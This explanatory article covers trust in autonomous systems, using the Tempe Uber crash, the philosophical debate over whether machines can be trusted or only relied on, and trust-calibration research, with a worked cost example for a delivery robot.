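# Trust in autonomous systems: when to trust robots, and whether AI can test their safety

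## Autonomous systems, trust and reliance

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Driverless taxis are the best-known example, and others include delivery drones, household robots and software agents. Researchers who study trust in these systems ask how safe they are and how much people should rely on them. Most of the evidence comes from driverless cars, because they have the longest public record.

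### The Tempe crash

Both questions arose in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018, when a test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a dry, lit road. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was testing the car, a modified Volvo XC90 controlled by Uber's experimental software. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was travelling at about 44 mph when its radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, some 350 feet away, which was far enough to stop. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then alternated between the two before classifying her for a while as a bicycle. It never classified her as a pedestrian.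 Each time the label changed, the software discarded the record of where she had been, treated her as a new object, and predicted that she would either stay where she was or travel along the next lane. Even if it had classified her as a pedestrian, it was not designed to assign pedestrians the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk.

The software determined that she was in the car's path 1.2 seconds before the car hit her at 39 mph. Uber had programmed the car to wait one second before braking, because the company worried that false alarms would make it brake violently for no reason. The pause also gave the person in the driver's seat time to take over, though the car gave no alert when it began. When the pause ended, the car could no longer avoid her without exceeding Uber's braking limit of 0.71 g (the car was capable of 0.92 g on that road). If the car could not prevent a crash, it was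 designed to sound a warning and slow gradually, not to brake fully to reduce the impact.

Uber employed the operator to watch the road and intervene, but she looked down about 6 seconds before the impact and did not look up until about 1 second before it. Her phone had been streaming a television show for the whole trip, and she spent 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads looking toward the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to react, probably enough to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

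The NTSB gave the operator's failure to monitor both the road and the software as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, poor oversight of operators, and lack of measures against automation complacency as contributing factors. Automation complacency is the loss of attention in people who supervise a machine that seldom fails. The impaired pedestrian's choice of where to cross and Arizona's limited oversight of testing also contributed. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each car from two to one. Its supervisors rarely looked at footage from the operator-facing camera, although the company had already caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule in under a year.

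### Operating conditions, failure rates and levels of automation

Uber allowed the car to drive itself, by day or night, only on routes the company had already mapped, at no more than 45 mph, off the highways, and out of heavy rain and snow. Such limits make up a system's operating conditions, the places, weather and tasks for which its makers designed it. Engineers call these the operational design domain. The software blocked automated driving away from the mapped routes, but the operator had to judge the weather. The crash happened within all these limits. Uber's operators told investigators that they met jaywalking pedestrians on their runs, so the hazard was ordinary for the place, but the software still could not handle it. Operating conditions define where and when a system is permitted to run, and someone has to establish separately that it can handle those conditions.

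How well an autonomous system copes can be measured by its failure rate, the number of failures per mile, hour or task under stated conditions. Uber's records listed 37 crashes and incidents between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, and in 33 of them another vehicle had run into the test car. Calculating a failure rate from these records would require knowing the miles driven and deciding whether those 33 count as failures. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, also had to decide what to count in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers started with 736 crashes on public roads that companies had reported to the federal regulator, all with the automation engaged. They judged only 22 percent of these serious enough that a person would have reported them to the police. Until 2025, the reporting rules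 had treated even a scraped undercarriage at a parking lot entrance as a crash. By the stricter standard, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, had 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or roughly 1.3 per million miles. Counting every reported incident would have given a much higher rate.

The consequences of a failure depend on whether a person is ready to step in. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving features into six levels, from 0 to 5. According to a chart by SAE (2022), a Level 2 feature steers and controls speed, but the driver must "constantly supervise" it and step in whenever safety requires. General Motors' SuperCruise and Ford's BlueCruise are Level 2 features. A Level 4 feature, such as the one in Waymo's taxis, does all the driving within its operating conditions and needs no human supervision. Level 3, which lets the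 driver look away but requires them to take over on request, is very rare, and no car has yet reached Level 5, which would mean driving itself everywhere. The levels describe the role that designers expect a person to play, regardless of what the person does. Under SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, someone who fails to watch the road while adaptive cruise control is on still has the role of driver.

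Uber's car did not fit neatly into one level of the scale. The NTSB described it as intended to be Level 4, since the software performed the whole driving task on its route, but the unfinished system needed supervision as constantly as any Level 2 car does. Finished Level 4 systems also need people. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, has issued guidance on training the remote assistants who support driverless fleets, and AVSC (2026) describes their work as an important operational function.

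### Reliance, trust and trustworthiness

Reliance is acting on the expectation that something will work, regardless of how one feels about it. A commuter who plans her morning around the 7.40 train relies on the train. Trust is an attitude. People who trust someone or something accept being vulnerable to it because they expect it to do what they need, as parents do when they leave a baby with a sitter. Psychologists commonly define trust in terms of this willingness to be vulnerable, according to a review by Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*. Philosophers disagree about whether people can trust a machine in this sense.

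Trustworthiness consists of the properties of a system, and of the people responsible for it, that would justify trust. A mechanic who understands brakes and tells customers when a repair is unnecessary is trustworthy even if a new customer suspects him of cheating. The definition has to include the people responsible for a machine because their conduct affects its safety. In Tempe, whether anyone at Uber was checking the camera footage mattered to the safety of the car as much as some parts of its software did.

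People can easily rely on a system without trusting it, or trust it without relying on it. A commuter may think the railway unreliable but take the train anyway because she has no other way to get to work. Her neighbour may believe that driverless taxis are safe but never ride in one because he prefers to cycle. Everett and colleagues point to evidence of both gaps with AI. In several studies, people reported trusting an AI system but did not use it, perhaps because new technology made them anxious or the risk seemed high. In a cross-cultural preprint, participants said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, yet they revised their judgements to a similar degree after advice from either. The second finding is weaker evidence about reliance, because many researchers would call a change of mind after advice persuasion rather than trust.

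Surveys of attitudes and records of behaviour are therefore poor substitutes for each other. The Tempe operator's conduct shows that she was relying on the software, but nobody can tell from the footage whether she trusted it, was bored and took a chance, or gave the matter no thought.

Overtrust means trusting a system more than its trustworthiness justifies, and undertrust means trusting it less than that. Engineers and psychologists call the corresponding behaviours misuse and disuse, terms from a 1997 paper by Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley. They defined misuse as overreliance on automation, which can lead people to monitor it poorly or make biased decisions. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001) describes disuse as the under-use of automated aids. An example of disuse is a driver who switches off automatic emergency braking after two false alarms and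 later hits a car that the system would have avoided.

Misuse and disuse of automation can have causes other than too much or too little trust. Parasuraman and Riley listed mental workload and risk, along with trust, among the factors that influence whether people use automation. IIHS likewise distinguishes two problems with Level 2 systems: many drivers trust them too much, and the monotony of supervising them reduces drivers' attention. Explaining a system's limits more clearly might correct the overtrust but would probably do little for the inattention. Apparent disuse can also occur without distrust, as it did at Uber. The company switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic braking whenever its own software was driving, because the two sets of radars ran on the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize commands from two sources.

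Safety and reliance also affect each other. According to research the NTSB reviewed, people are worse at noticing failures in automation that seldom fails, so a supervisor is likely to become more complacent as the system improves. The agency had already found driver inattention and overreliance on automation among the causes of two crashes of Level 2 cars, in Florida in 2016 and in California in 2018. An engineer who halves a supervised system's failure rate therefore cannot assume that the supervisor will still catch the same share of the remaining failures.

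### What a test consists of

A test of an autonomous system has four parts: the system itself, a set of situations to put it in, a simulator or track to replace the open road, and a rule for what counts as failure. A simulator is a program that replaces the physical world.

After the Tempe crash, Volvo ran such a test on the factory-fitted warning and braking system that Uber had switched off. Its engineers simulated 20 versions of the crash, varying the woman's walking speed and crossing angle but keeping her moving in a straight line at a constant pace. The simulator reproduced the car's known position and speed and assumed that the car's sensors worked ideally. With no response from the driver, the automatic brakes prevented a collision in 17 versions and cut the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three.

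The brakes failed in three of the 20 versions if any contact counts as failure, and in none if only an impact above 10 mph counts. The assumption of ideal sensors matters even more than the definition of failure. Volvo's simulation assumed that the car would recognise the pedestrian as soon as she came fully into view, at 50 metres, whereas Uber's car had detected something in good time but failed to establish what it was and where it was going. The 20 versions also do not give a failure rate for ordinary driving, because they were not chosen in proportion to how often such situations occur.

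Thatcham Research, a British organisation, used a closed course instead of a simulator. It drove the same model of Volvo at the speed of the crash car toward a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. The test relied on real sensors, so it partly answers the doubt about Volvo's assumption. Uber also re-ran the crash in simulation with its software as of September 2018. The car began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the woman. This is weaker evidence of general improvement, because Uber had changed the software in response to that same crash, and avoiding it in simulation shows little about how the software would handle other situations.

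In earlier safety tests of autonomous systems, engineers devised the situations and people interpreted the results. AI programs can now do either job. An AI tester looks for failures in the system or estimates how often they happen, and an AI judge decides whether its behaviour was safe or acceptable.

Some philosophers hold that people can rely on machines but cannot trust them, because machines lack the good will or the responsiveness to commitments that trust requires. Others hold that trust in a machine can be warranted if people trust it because it is trustworthy, and only to the degree that it is. Experiments can test whether people's trust does follow the evidence. Some would judge safety by the real-world record, comparing the harm that autonomous systems do with the harm that people do at the same tasks. Advocates of AI testing hold that AI testers should search for dangerous failures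 in simulators before those failures happen to anyone. Advocates of the safety case hold that test results should be part of a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. They also hold that someone independent of the developer should examine this argument.

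## The view that machines can be relied on but not trusted

Some philosophers accept that people can sensibly depend on machines but deny that this ever amounts to trust. Their argument goes back to Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), in which she asked how trusting people differs from merely relying on them. In one of her examples, someone has poisoned the food in a shop. Customers may keep buying there because they have nowhere else to go, counting on new security guards to frighten off poisoners. They still rely on the people around them, but only on those people's fear of getting caught. Before the poisoning, they had relied on others to wish them no harm, and Baier thought this reliance on good will was what made their attitude trust.

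When something goes wrong, people who trusted someone can be let down or even betrayed, while those who merely relied on them can only be disappointed. The philosopher Immanuel Kant kept such regular habits that his neighbours used him as a clock. Baier wrote that if he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down. As a first approximation, she defined trust as accepting the possibility of harm from another person's ill will or indifference without expecting it.

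### Good will and commitment

Suppose a care home uses a robot to lift patients from their beds into wheelchairs. The manufacturer sold it as safe for this, and the home's manager decided it could work without a nurse in the room. One morning the robot's grip slips and it drops a patient, who breaks her hip. Had she trusted the robot, the manufacturer or the manager, and which of them let her down?

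On Baier's account, she could rely on the robot's grip, as Kant's neighbours relied on his habits, but she could not trust the robot, because it had no good will toward her. She could trust the manager and the nurses, and whether they betrayed her depends on their attitude to her safety. The manager betrayed her if he knew that the grip was failing and kept the robot running to save on wages. But if everyone took great care and nobody could have found the fault, it was an accident and nobody betrayed her.

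Baier also noticed that people can fail those who trust them by doing more than they were asked to. Her example was a babysitter who repaints the nursery purple because he thinks it would look better. Even if he means well, he has acted in an untrustworthy way as a babysitter. A patient who agreed to let nurses lift her, and then found that the home had given the job to a machine, might have a similar complaint even before any fall.

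Good will may not be what distinguishes trust from reliance. A confidence trickster relies on his victim's good will, but nobody would say that he trusts her. Katherine Hawley, a philosopher at the University of St Andrews, proposed in 2014 that trust depends on commitment instead. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains her view with a case about lunch. A man always brings too much food to work because he misjudges quantities, and a colleague relies on him for the leftovers. He has promised her nothing, so she has no grounds for complaint if he finishes it all one day. But if they regularly eat together, and he tells her what he plans to bring and hears how much she looks forward to it, he has arguably made a commitment. If he then brings nothing, she can reasonably feel betrayed and expect an apology.

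Some behaviour is therefore open to neither trust nor distrust. Hawley (2015), in *(Un)trustworthiness and (In)competence*, imagined trusting a colleague to remind her of a meeting and feeling cross when no reminder came. The mistake would be Hawley's, because the colleague had no obligation to remind her and so did not prove untrustworthy. If robots make no commitments, the same holds for them. On this account, a patient who says after the fall that she had always distrusted the robot is as confused as one who says that she had trusted it. She should say instead that she had thought it unreliable.

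Hawley also stressed that people can be untrustworthy without being dishonest. Some are nice but cannot refuse a request, so they take on too much and do it badly, while others overestimate their own skill. The care home's manager might likewise be fond of his patients and sincerely promise their families that every lift will be safe, yet employ too few nurses to watch the robot. He would then have let the patient down by making a commitment he was in no position to keep.

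### From people to machines

Both accounts imply that people who depend on a machine are relying on it rather than trusting it, however warmly they feel about it. Trust leaves a person open to betrayal, and one party can betray another only by lacking the good will the other counted on or by breaking a commitment. Machines have no good will and make no commitments, so they cannot betray anyone.

Ryan (2020) developed this argument in detail in *In AI We Trust*. He was responding to the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, which had called for everyone and everything involved in an AI system to be trustworthy, including the technology itself. Ryan compared three accounts of trust. All three require a person to have confidence in the other party, believe it is competent, and be vulnerable to what it does. He granted that AI can meet these conditions. A passenger can be confident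 that a self-driving car will deliver her safely, the car may be good at driving, and she is vulnerable to what it does.

The accounts differ over motives. What Ryan calls the rational account defines trust as a prediction that the other party will perform, whatever that party's motives. AI can be trusted in this sense, but Ryan argued that such prediction is only reliance. He borrowed the philosopher Nancy Potter's example of a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well because he fears legal sanctions. The women can predict his behaviour accurately, so on the rational account they could trust him. Ryan took this to show that the account leaves out something essential.

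Ryan drew the affective account of trust from Baier and the philosopher Karen Jones. On this account, the trusted party must care about the person who relies on them and act partly for that reason. Engineers can program a machine to display concern, but Ryan argued that nothing matters to a machine without feelings. On the normative account, the trusted party must understand what others expect of it, be free to decide whether to do it, and be an appropriate party to blame if it fails. Ryan held that AI cannot be morally responsible in this way.

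He tested the conclusion on a story by the philosopher Herman Tavani, who imagined owning a self-driving car with a robot chauffeur. Tavani's wife urgently needs to get to hospital, but the robot refuses to drive through a red light and resists when he tries to take the controls. Tavani said he would feel let down, but admitted that it would be unfair to accuse the robot of betrayal, because its programming left it no freedom to act differently. The story gives weaker support than it seems to, because it does not isolate what the machine lacks. A conscientious human chauffeur might also refuse to run the light, and many people would not call that betrayal either.

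Ryan confined his argument to narrow AI, meaning systems built for limited tasks, and set aside more general systems as speculative. Software agents now handle a much wider range of work, but Ryan's reasons could still apply, because wider abilities do not by themselves give a system feelings or make it a suitable target of blame. An agent can also easily produce the sentence "I will book your flight by noon". On Hawley's account, whether the agent can be trusted to do so depends on whom that sentence commits. A supporter of the view would say that if it commits anyone, it commits the company that offers the agent.

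Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist then at the University of Bath, reached a similar conclusion for a different reason. In *No One Should Trust AI*, Bryson (2018) described trust as a relationship between peers in which one side believes the other's promises without knowing for certain what it will do. She argued that AI is a set of techniques for building software and not a peer. She added that people should not need to trust it, because developers can record who wrote the code, which data they used and how they tested the product, and can measure how likely the system is to do its task.

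Her example was the driverless car. She wrote that within a week of every fatality, the world had known what the car perceived and why it acted as it did. The Tempe crash does not fit that description well, since the NTSB did not publish its full reconstruction until 2019, the year after the crash. Developers can also know things about a machine that other people cannot. The patient in the care home has never seen the robot's logs and could not interpret them if she had. She depends on other people to have measured its failure rate honestly, so even with accountability she must trust those people instead of the machine.

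The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, one of the 52 members of the Commission's group, objected to the phrase "trustworthy AI". In a 2019 commentary excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre as *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, he called the group's guiding idea "conceptual nonsense", arguing that only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. He was not proud of the compromise, but still thought the guidelines were the best in the world on their subject. His complaint was also political. As AlgorithmWatch reported in *No red lines*, he uses "ethics washing" to mean companies joining an ethical debate to delay or prevent legal regulation.

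### Who answers for a failure

Ryan and Bryson fear that describing machines as trusted changes whom people blame. If the patient trusted the care robot, then the robot seems to have betrayed her, and the manufacturer and the manager can present themselves as bystanders.

Some philosophers have argued that makers are less responsible for machines that learn. Ryan discussed Andreas Matthias's argument that nobody has enough control over such a machine to fairly take responsibility for everything it does. Ryan answered that companies already have to ensure that their products do not cause harm, and that they remain responsible when a product behaves differently from its design. He wrote that it would be absurd for a carmaker to disclaim responsibility for a crash caused by a fault in its own Level 4 or Level 5 software. He thought that if the prospect of liability slows companies down, that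 is a reason to welcome it.

Bryson extended the point to the law. Legal penalties deter people because people suffer when they lose money, status or freedom, and nobody knows how to build an AI system that penalties would deter in that way. She wrote that an AI system treated as a legal person would be "the ultimate shell company", because companies could leave their debts and guilt with an entity that has nothing to lose.

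There is some experimental evidence that machines weaken people's sense of responsibility. Everett and colleagues describe a simulated drone-strike task in which participants felt less responsible for their decisions when an AI system assisted them. In simulated flight tasks, people who received AI recommendations made more errors than those who did not, both by acting wrongly and by failing to act. The reviewers suggest that the participants felt less accountable, but they may just have stopped checking. Neither experiment tested Ryan and Bryson's charge, because both compared people with and without AI help. To test it, researchers would have to describe the same machine as trustworthy to some participants and as reliable to others, and then ask who should pay for an accident.

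Investigators can also explain a machine's errors without blaming the machine. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB traced the software's mistakes but attributed the crash to people and organisations.

Moving trust from the robot to its makers is difficult because the makers are usually companies. Ryan leaves room for trust in organisations, though he notes that philosophers disagree about whether this is more than trust in the people who work there. In *Trustworthy groups and organisations* (2017), Hawley argued that the distinction between being trustworthy and being merely reliable matters less for groups than for individuals. If she was right, the patient's attitudes to the manufacturer and the robot may be more alike than Ryan's argument suggests. In *Trusting groups* (2023), Bennett replied that an account based on commitment can cover groups as well. A company can bind itself by contract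 and pay damages, so the patient's legal claim does not depend on settling this question.

Onora O'Neill, a philosopher whose work Ryan uses throughout, gives advice that is useful whichever side is right. She argues that people should stop asking how to increase trust and ask who or what is trustworthy, and in which respects. She judges trustworthiness by competence, honesty and reliability. In a passage Ryan quotes, she points out that deceivers often win trust while trustworthy people often fail to get it, so a high level of trust is not an achievement in itself. A daughter choosing a care home for her mother could follow this advice by asking how often the robot has dropped someone, whether the home reports such falls to families, and who watches when the robot lifts residents, instead of relying on a brochure designed to reassure her.

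### Replies from philosophers who allow trust in machines

In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* (2022), C. Thi Nguyen argues that trust need not concern another party's motives. One form of trust, he says, is relying on something after having stopped asking whether it is reliable. A climber who trusts her rope stops thinking about its strength and concentrates on the rock. People also trust their own memory in this way, as many now do search engines and online calendars. Nguyen argues that they do so because nobody has time to check everything, and that the habit makes them very vulnerable.

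Nguyen also answers the argument from betrayal. When people trust in this way, they make an outside thing part of how they think and act, so its failure can feel like a betrayal by part of themselves. The patient who stopped worrying about the robot and let it take her full weight trusted it in this sense, and it failed her much as a weak knee might have. His account explains her shock better than calling her disappointed does, but comparing the robot to a part of her body does not settle who owes her compensation.

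Baier's followers can accept all this and reply that Nguyen has described a different attitude that is also called trust. Part of the dispute would then be verbal, but they would still have to explain why his attitude is not simply reliance. A nervous climber who checks every knot relies on her rope just as much as a calm one, so the attitude Nguyen describes involves more than reliance. This attitude may also contribute to automation complacency.

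Mark Coeckelbergh focuses on how robots appear to the people who deal with them. He accepts that artefacts do not meet the usual criteria for trust but argues, in words that Ryan quotes, that they can support "virtual trust" or "quasi trust" when they appear as "quasi-others". If the care robot has a face and says "I've got you" in a gentle voice, the patient may respond to it much as she would to a nurse. On Coeckelbergh's account, she had placed a kind of trust in the robot, and her feeling that it let her down is part of what happened to her and does not need to be corrected.

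There is evidence that people do see machines this way. In a preprint that Everett and colleagues cite, participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not to say the same of the moon or the number five. Ryan replies that people can say what they like, but that quasi-trust is misplaced trust, which can mislead them about what the machine is and hide the company behind it. The survey cannot settle the dispute between the two men, who agree about how people react but not about whether the reaction makes sense. On the practical question, the care robot example supports Ryan's view, since the robot's gentle voice would encourage just as much trust if its grip were bad.

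Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp defend the phrase "trustworthy AI", which Metzinger called nonsense. In *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), they argue that being trustworthy means meeting one's obligations, and that an AI system's obligations come from its function. A heart that does not pump fails to do what hearts ought to do, even though it has made no promise. In the same way, a robot made to lift patients safely ought to lift them safely, and it is trustworthy to the extent that it is disposed to do so. Engineers use the word similarly. For example, Tate (2021), in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, judges a system's trustworthiness partly by whether it dependably does its intended job well.

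On this account the robot failed the patient, because it did not do what it was for. But one fall would not prove it untrustworthy, since even a very dependable lifting robot will occasionally drop someone. Investigators would need to know how often it drops patients and under what conditions. Critics can object that failing to do what one "ought" to do, in this sense, is not enough for betrayal. A heart ought to pump, but a patient with heart failure has no grievance against her heart. Simion and Kelp can accept that and still call the robot trustworthy, provided that trustworthiness does not require the capacity to betray, which is the premise on which they and Ryan actually disagree.

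### What the disagreement changes

The care home can't use any of these positions to decide whether to keep using the robot, because deciding whether a machine is a proper object of trust doesn't establish how often it fails. Suppose the robot drops one patient in every 200,000 lifts, and nurses doing the same kind of lift drop one in every 50,000. Ryan would call the robot more reliable than the nurses in this respect, and Simion and Kelp would count the figures as evidence that it is trustworthy, but all three would need the same figures. They would also want to know whether the robot's patients were lighter or easier to lift.

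The disagreement matters more after a fall. Ryan and Bryson insist that a person or an organisation must answer for it, and they think that talk of trusting robots makes it easier for those responsible to avoid doing so. Simion and Kelp can also hold people responsible. They can say that the robot failed to meet its obligations and that the manufacturer must pay, just as a mechanic can call a brake faulty and blame the factory. The danger is that some people will blame the robot without holding anyone responsible. The home can repair or replace the robot, but a patient who wants to know why no nurse was in the room will have to ask the manager.

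## The view that trust in a machine can be warranted

People who design and study machines have mostly set aside the unsettled philosophical question of whether a machine is a proper object of trust. They observe that people trust machines anyway, that this trust changes what people do, and that it can be well or badly founded. Benk, Kerstan and colleagues (2023), in *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI*, describe the usual position that people should base their trust on how trustworthy the system is, so that they trust it neither too much nor too little. The idea is older than today's AI and comes from research on autopilots, ships and factories.

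### Trust as a guide to reliance

Most of this work goes back to *Trust in automation*, a review by two engineers at the University of Iowa (Lee and See, 2004). They began with cases where people relied on automation too much or too little. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit of having them. Lee and See thought trust helped explain both kinds of mistake.

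Lee and See defined trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the individual is uncertain and vulnerable. The agent can be a person or a machine because, unlike Baier's account, this definition does not require good will.

Suppose a pharmacist uses a delivery robot to take medicines to housebound customers. She forms beliefs about the robot from what she has seen and heard of it, and those beliefs shape her trust. Her trust inclines her to send it out alone, but whether she does also depends on how busy she is and how confident she feels about delivering the medicines herself. Lee and See took this sequence of belief, attitude, intention and behaviour from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein. Lee and See argued that trust matters most when a machine is too complex to understand fully and when no procedure covers the situation.

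The pharmacist could base her trust on three kinds of information. Performance is what the machine does, such as its record of completed deliveries. Process is how it works, for example whether it stops when mud covers its camera. Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether they meant it for pavements like hers or for warehouse floors. Purpose corresponds to benevolence in trust between people. Lee and See accepted that automation has no intentions of its own, but held that it embodies its designers' intentions. Trust based on only one of these kinds of information tends to be fragile. If the pharmacist knows only the robot's record, she will have little basis for judging whether to trust it when the council digs up the pavement.

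Lee and See used three measures of how well trust fits a machine. Calibration is the match between a person's trust and the machine's capability. Resolution is how precisely a person's trust reflects differences in capability. It is poor if the pharmacist's trust barely changes when the robot improves from one failure in 50 trips to one in 1,000. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to particular functions and moments. The pharmacist might trust the robot on pavements but not at kerbs, or trust it less once rain begins. Lee and See wrote that weather can degrade automation until relying on it is no longer appropriate.

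People can match their trust to a machine's reliability to some extent. In experiments that Lee and See reviewed, a fault in one automatic controller did not reduce operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently. A small fault with unpredictable effects damaged trust more than a large, constant one. People also kept relying on faulty automation if they knew about the fault in advance, which is often reasonable because they can work around a fault they understand. But if a machine was unreliable at first, people trusted it less even after it improved, perhaps because someone who has switched off a controller cannot see it working better.

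Lee and See advised engineers to "design for appropriate trust not greater trust". They suggested that a simpler, less capable machine might sometimes be better, if its users could understand it well enough to know when to rely on it.

### Trust in a stated contract

A person's trust can match a machine's capability by luck, as when a pharmacist trusts a robot to the right degree only because it has a friendly face. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, therefore asked why people trust a machine as well as how much they trust it.

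Jacovi and colleagues argued that trust in an AI system is always trust that it will keep a "contract", meaning a behaviour that someone expects of it in a particular context. The term builds on Hawley's idea that trust depends on commitment. They did not think that machines make promises, and they liked the word partly because it implies an obligation on the developer. A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it is capable of keeping it. A person trusts the system if she sees some risk, believes the system can keep the contract, and accepts being vulnerable to its actions.

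They insisted that people state the contract, because even "I trust it to be right" is ambiguous. They imagined an AI system that sorts cases into two classes and is right half the time, no better than chance. If its mistakes are random, nobody can use it. But an explanation might show that it is usually right about some kinds of case and usually wrong about others, as a credit-scoring system might be more accurate for some groups of applicants. The explanation would not change the system's accuracy, but it would let a loan officer tell when to believe it. They concluded that trust in correctness requires access to the patterns that separate right answers from wrong ones, which a high average score does not supply.

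They define trust as warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. For example, a company with a large budget may produce both an accurate system and a polished screen. A user who trusts the system because of the screen has unwarranted trust, even though the system is trustworthy. If the company later ships a poor system with an equally polished screen, he will trust that one too.

This definition suggests an experiment in which researchers measure how much people trust a system, change how trustworthy it is, and measure that trust again. They might handicap the system, improve its predictions or secretly replace it with one that is always right. The more people's trust follows the change, the more of it was warranted.

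The test needs care, because people cannot respond to a change they have had no chance to detect. Suppose the robot normally fails on one dry trip in 500, and researchers double the rate to one in 250. A pharmacist who sends it out five times a week would wait almost a year, on average, to see a failure. If her trust held steady until then, that would not prove it was unrelated to the robot's quality. Researchers would have to make a larger change, or publish new figures and see whether she read them. Jacovi and colleagues themselves called methods for testing whether trust is warranted underdeveloped.

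*On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (Baltes, Speith and colleagues, 2025) explains a related distinction that philosophers draw. Trust is well-grounded if it matches the other party's trustworthiness, and justified if it rests on good evidence. A person who reads forged performance reports may be justified in trusting an untrustworthy machine, but her trust is still unwarranted by the causal definition.

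### What a person can check

The work of Lee and See and of Jacovi and colleagues suggests five conditions that a person can check before relying on a machine, though neither group wrote a checklist for users. The first is that the machine's makers have stated its task and operating conditions, and the second is that there is evidence of how it performs in those conditions. The third is that someone will notice if it fails, and the fourth is that someone can then recover the situation. The fifth is that a person or organisation is accountable for any harm.

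The claim that a robot "delivers medicines safely" is too vague to check. "It carries up to five kilograms along pavements within two kilometres of the shop, in any weather except snow" is better, because the pharmacist can tell whether it covers a given trip. The claim should also include the stakes, because a robot that is good enough to carry shampoo may not be good enough to carry insulin. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) uses a definition that ties trustworthiness to a system's authority and the possible consequences of its actions.

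Test results are useful only to the extent that the test resembles the real task. Jacovi and colleagues wrote that when people trust a system because of its results, they are essentially trusting the way it was evaluated. Records from actual use are realistic, but nobody controls which situations they include. A purpose-built test can concentrate on one hazard, but its mix of cases may differ from what the user will meet. Hobbs and colleagues, writing for the US Space Force, NASA and the National Reconnaissance Office, faced an extreme version of this problem because engineers cannot fully reproduce the radiation, gravity and dust of space on the ground. The pharmacist's version is easier, since she can ask where the manufacturer logged its test trips and how many took place in the rain.

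The Royal Majesty's crew did not meet the third condition, noticing failure. One remedy is for the machine to report its own difficulties. Israelsen (2017), in *I can assure [...] that it's going to be all right*, describes an unmanned vehicle that tries to leave a road network while a pursuer chases it. Its operator does not know how it makes decisions, but it can report how likely its plan is to succeed, or that the mission is not going as expected. Israelsen calls such messages assurances, a term he defines to cover anything about the machine that raises or lowers a user's trust. An assurance can therefore raise trust without being true. The title quotes HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which gives this assurance after killing most of the crew. The pharmacist should check the robot's "delivered" messages against what her customers tell her.

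Recovery has received less attention. Jacovi and colleagues listed documents and methods that developers could use to meet the European Commission's requirements for trustworthy AI, but they listed none for the required fallback plan. Recovery also depends on noticing the problem in time, which the Tempe operator failed to do. For the pharmacist, recovery may mean having a driver who can deliver a second package before the customer misses a dose.

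The last condition comes mostly from research on trust between people. Lee and See noted that regulation and legal recourse make institutions easier to trust, because they constrain behaviour and provide a safety net. They cited an experiment in which people's trust in each other fell substantially after researchers removed the binding contracts between them. Recourse may therefore make it reasonable to rely on someone without creating trust that lasts once the recourse is gone. Jacovi and colleagues left the developer out of their model and classed trust in a developer as trust between people, to which their definition of warrant does not apply. The condition is still worth checking, since a pedestrian knocked over by the robot will want to know whether the shop, the manufacturer or an insurer pays.

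### Wet trips and dry trips

An example shows why operating conditions matter so much. Suppose the pharmacist's robot fails on 0.2 percent of dry trips and 8 percent of wet ones, and one trip in ten is wet. Overall it fails on 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 8 = 0.98 percent of trips, or about 1 percent. Each failure costs her $100 in lost medicine and emergency couriers. For $2, an assistant can watch a trip through the robot's camera and steer the robot out of trouble, which always prevents the failure. This check saves, on average, $100 times the chance of failure, so it pays for itself when that chance is above 2 percent.

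| Policy over 100 trips | Cost of checks | Expected cost of failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never check | $0 | $98 | $98 |
| Always check | $200 | $0 | $200 |
| Check only when wet | $20 | $18 | $38 |

A pharmacist who believes that the robot fails about 1 percent of the time is correct, and her trust is well calibrated to the robot as a whole. Because 1 percent is below the 2 percent threshold for checking, she never checks, and she loses $98 per hundred trips, $80 of it on the ten wet trips. Her trust does not fall when it rains, so it lacks what Lee and See called temporal specificity. If she trusted the robot on dry days and checked it on wet ones, she would lose $38.

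The saving depends on her recognising wet trips. If she mistakes half of them for dry ones, the total rises to $68. The saving also depends on what the robot is carrying. If a failure costs $2,000 because the package holds insulin, a check saves money on average whenever the chance of failure is above 0.1 percent, so she should check dry trips too.

An average failure rate measured in one town can also mislead people in another. In a town where one trip in a hundred is wet, the same robot would fail on about 0.28 percent of trips, and a manufacturer that tested it there could honestly advertise that figure. In a town where half the trips are wet, it would fail on 4.1 percent. A pharmacist there who relied on the local average would check every trip, which would cost her $200 per hundred trips. Checking only the wet ones would cost her $110. People who rely on the average will trust the robot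 too much in the rain and, in the rainy town, too little when it is dry.

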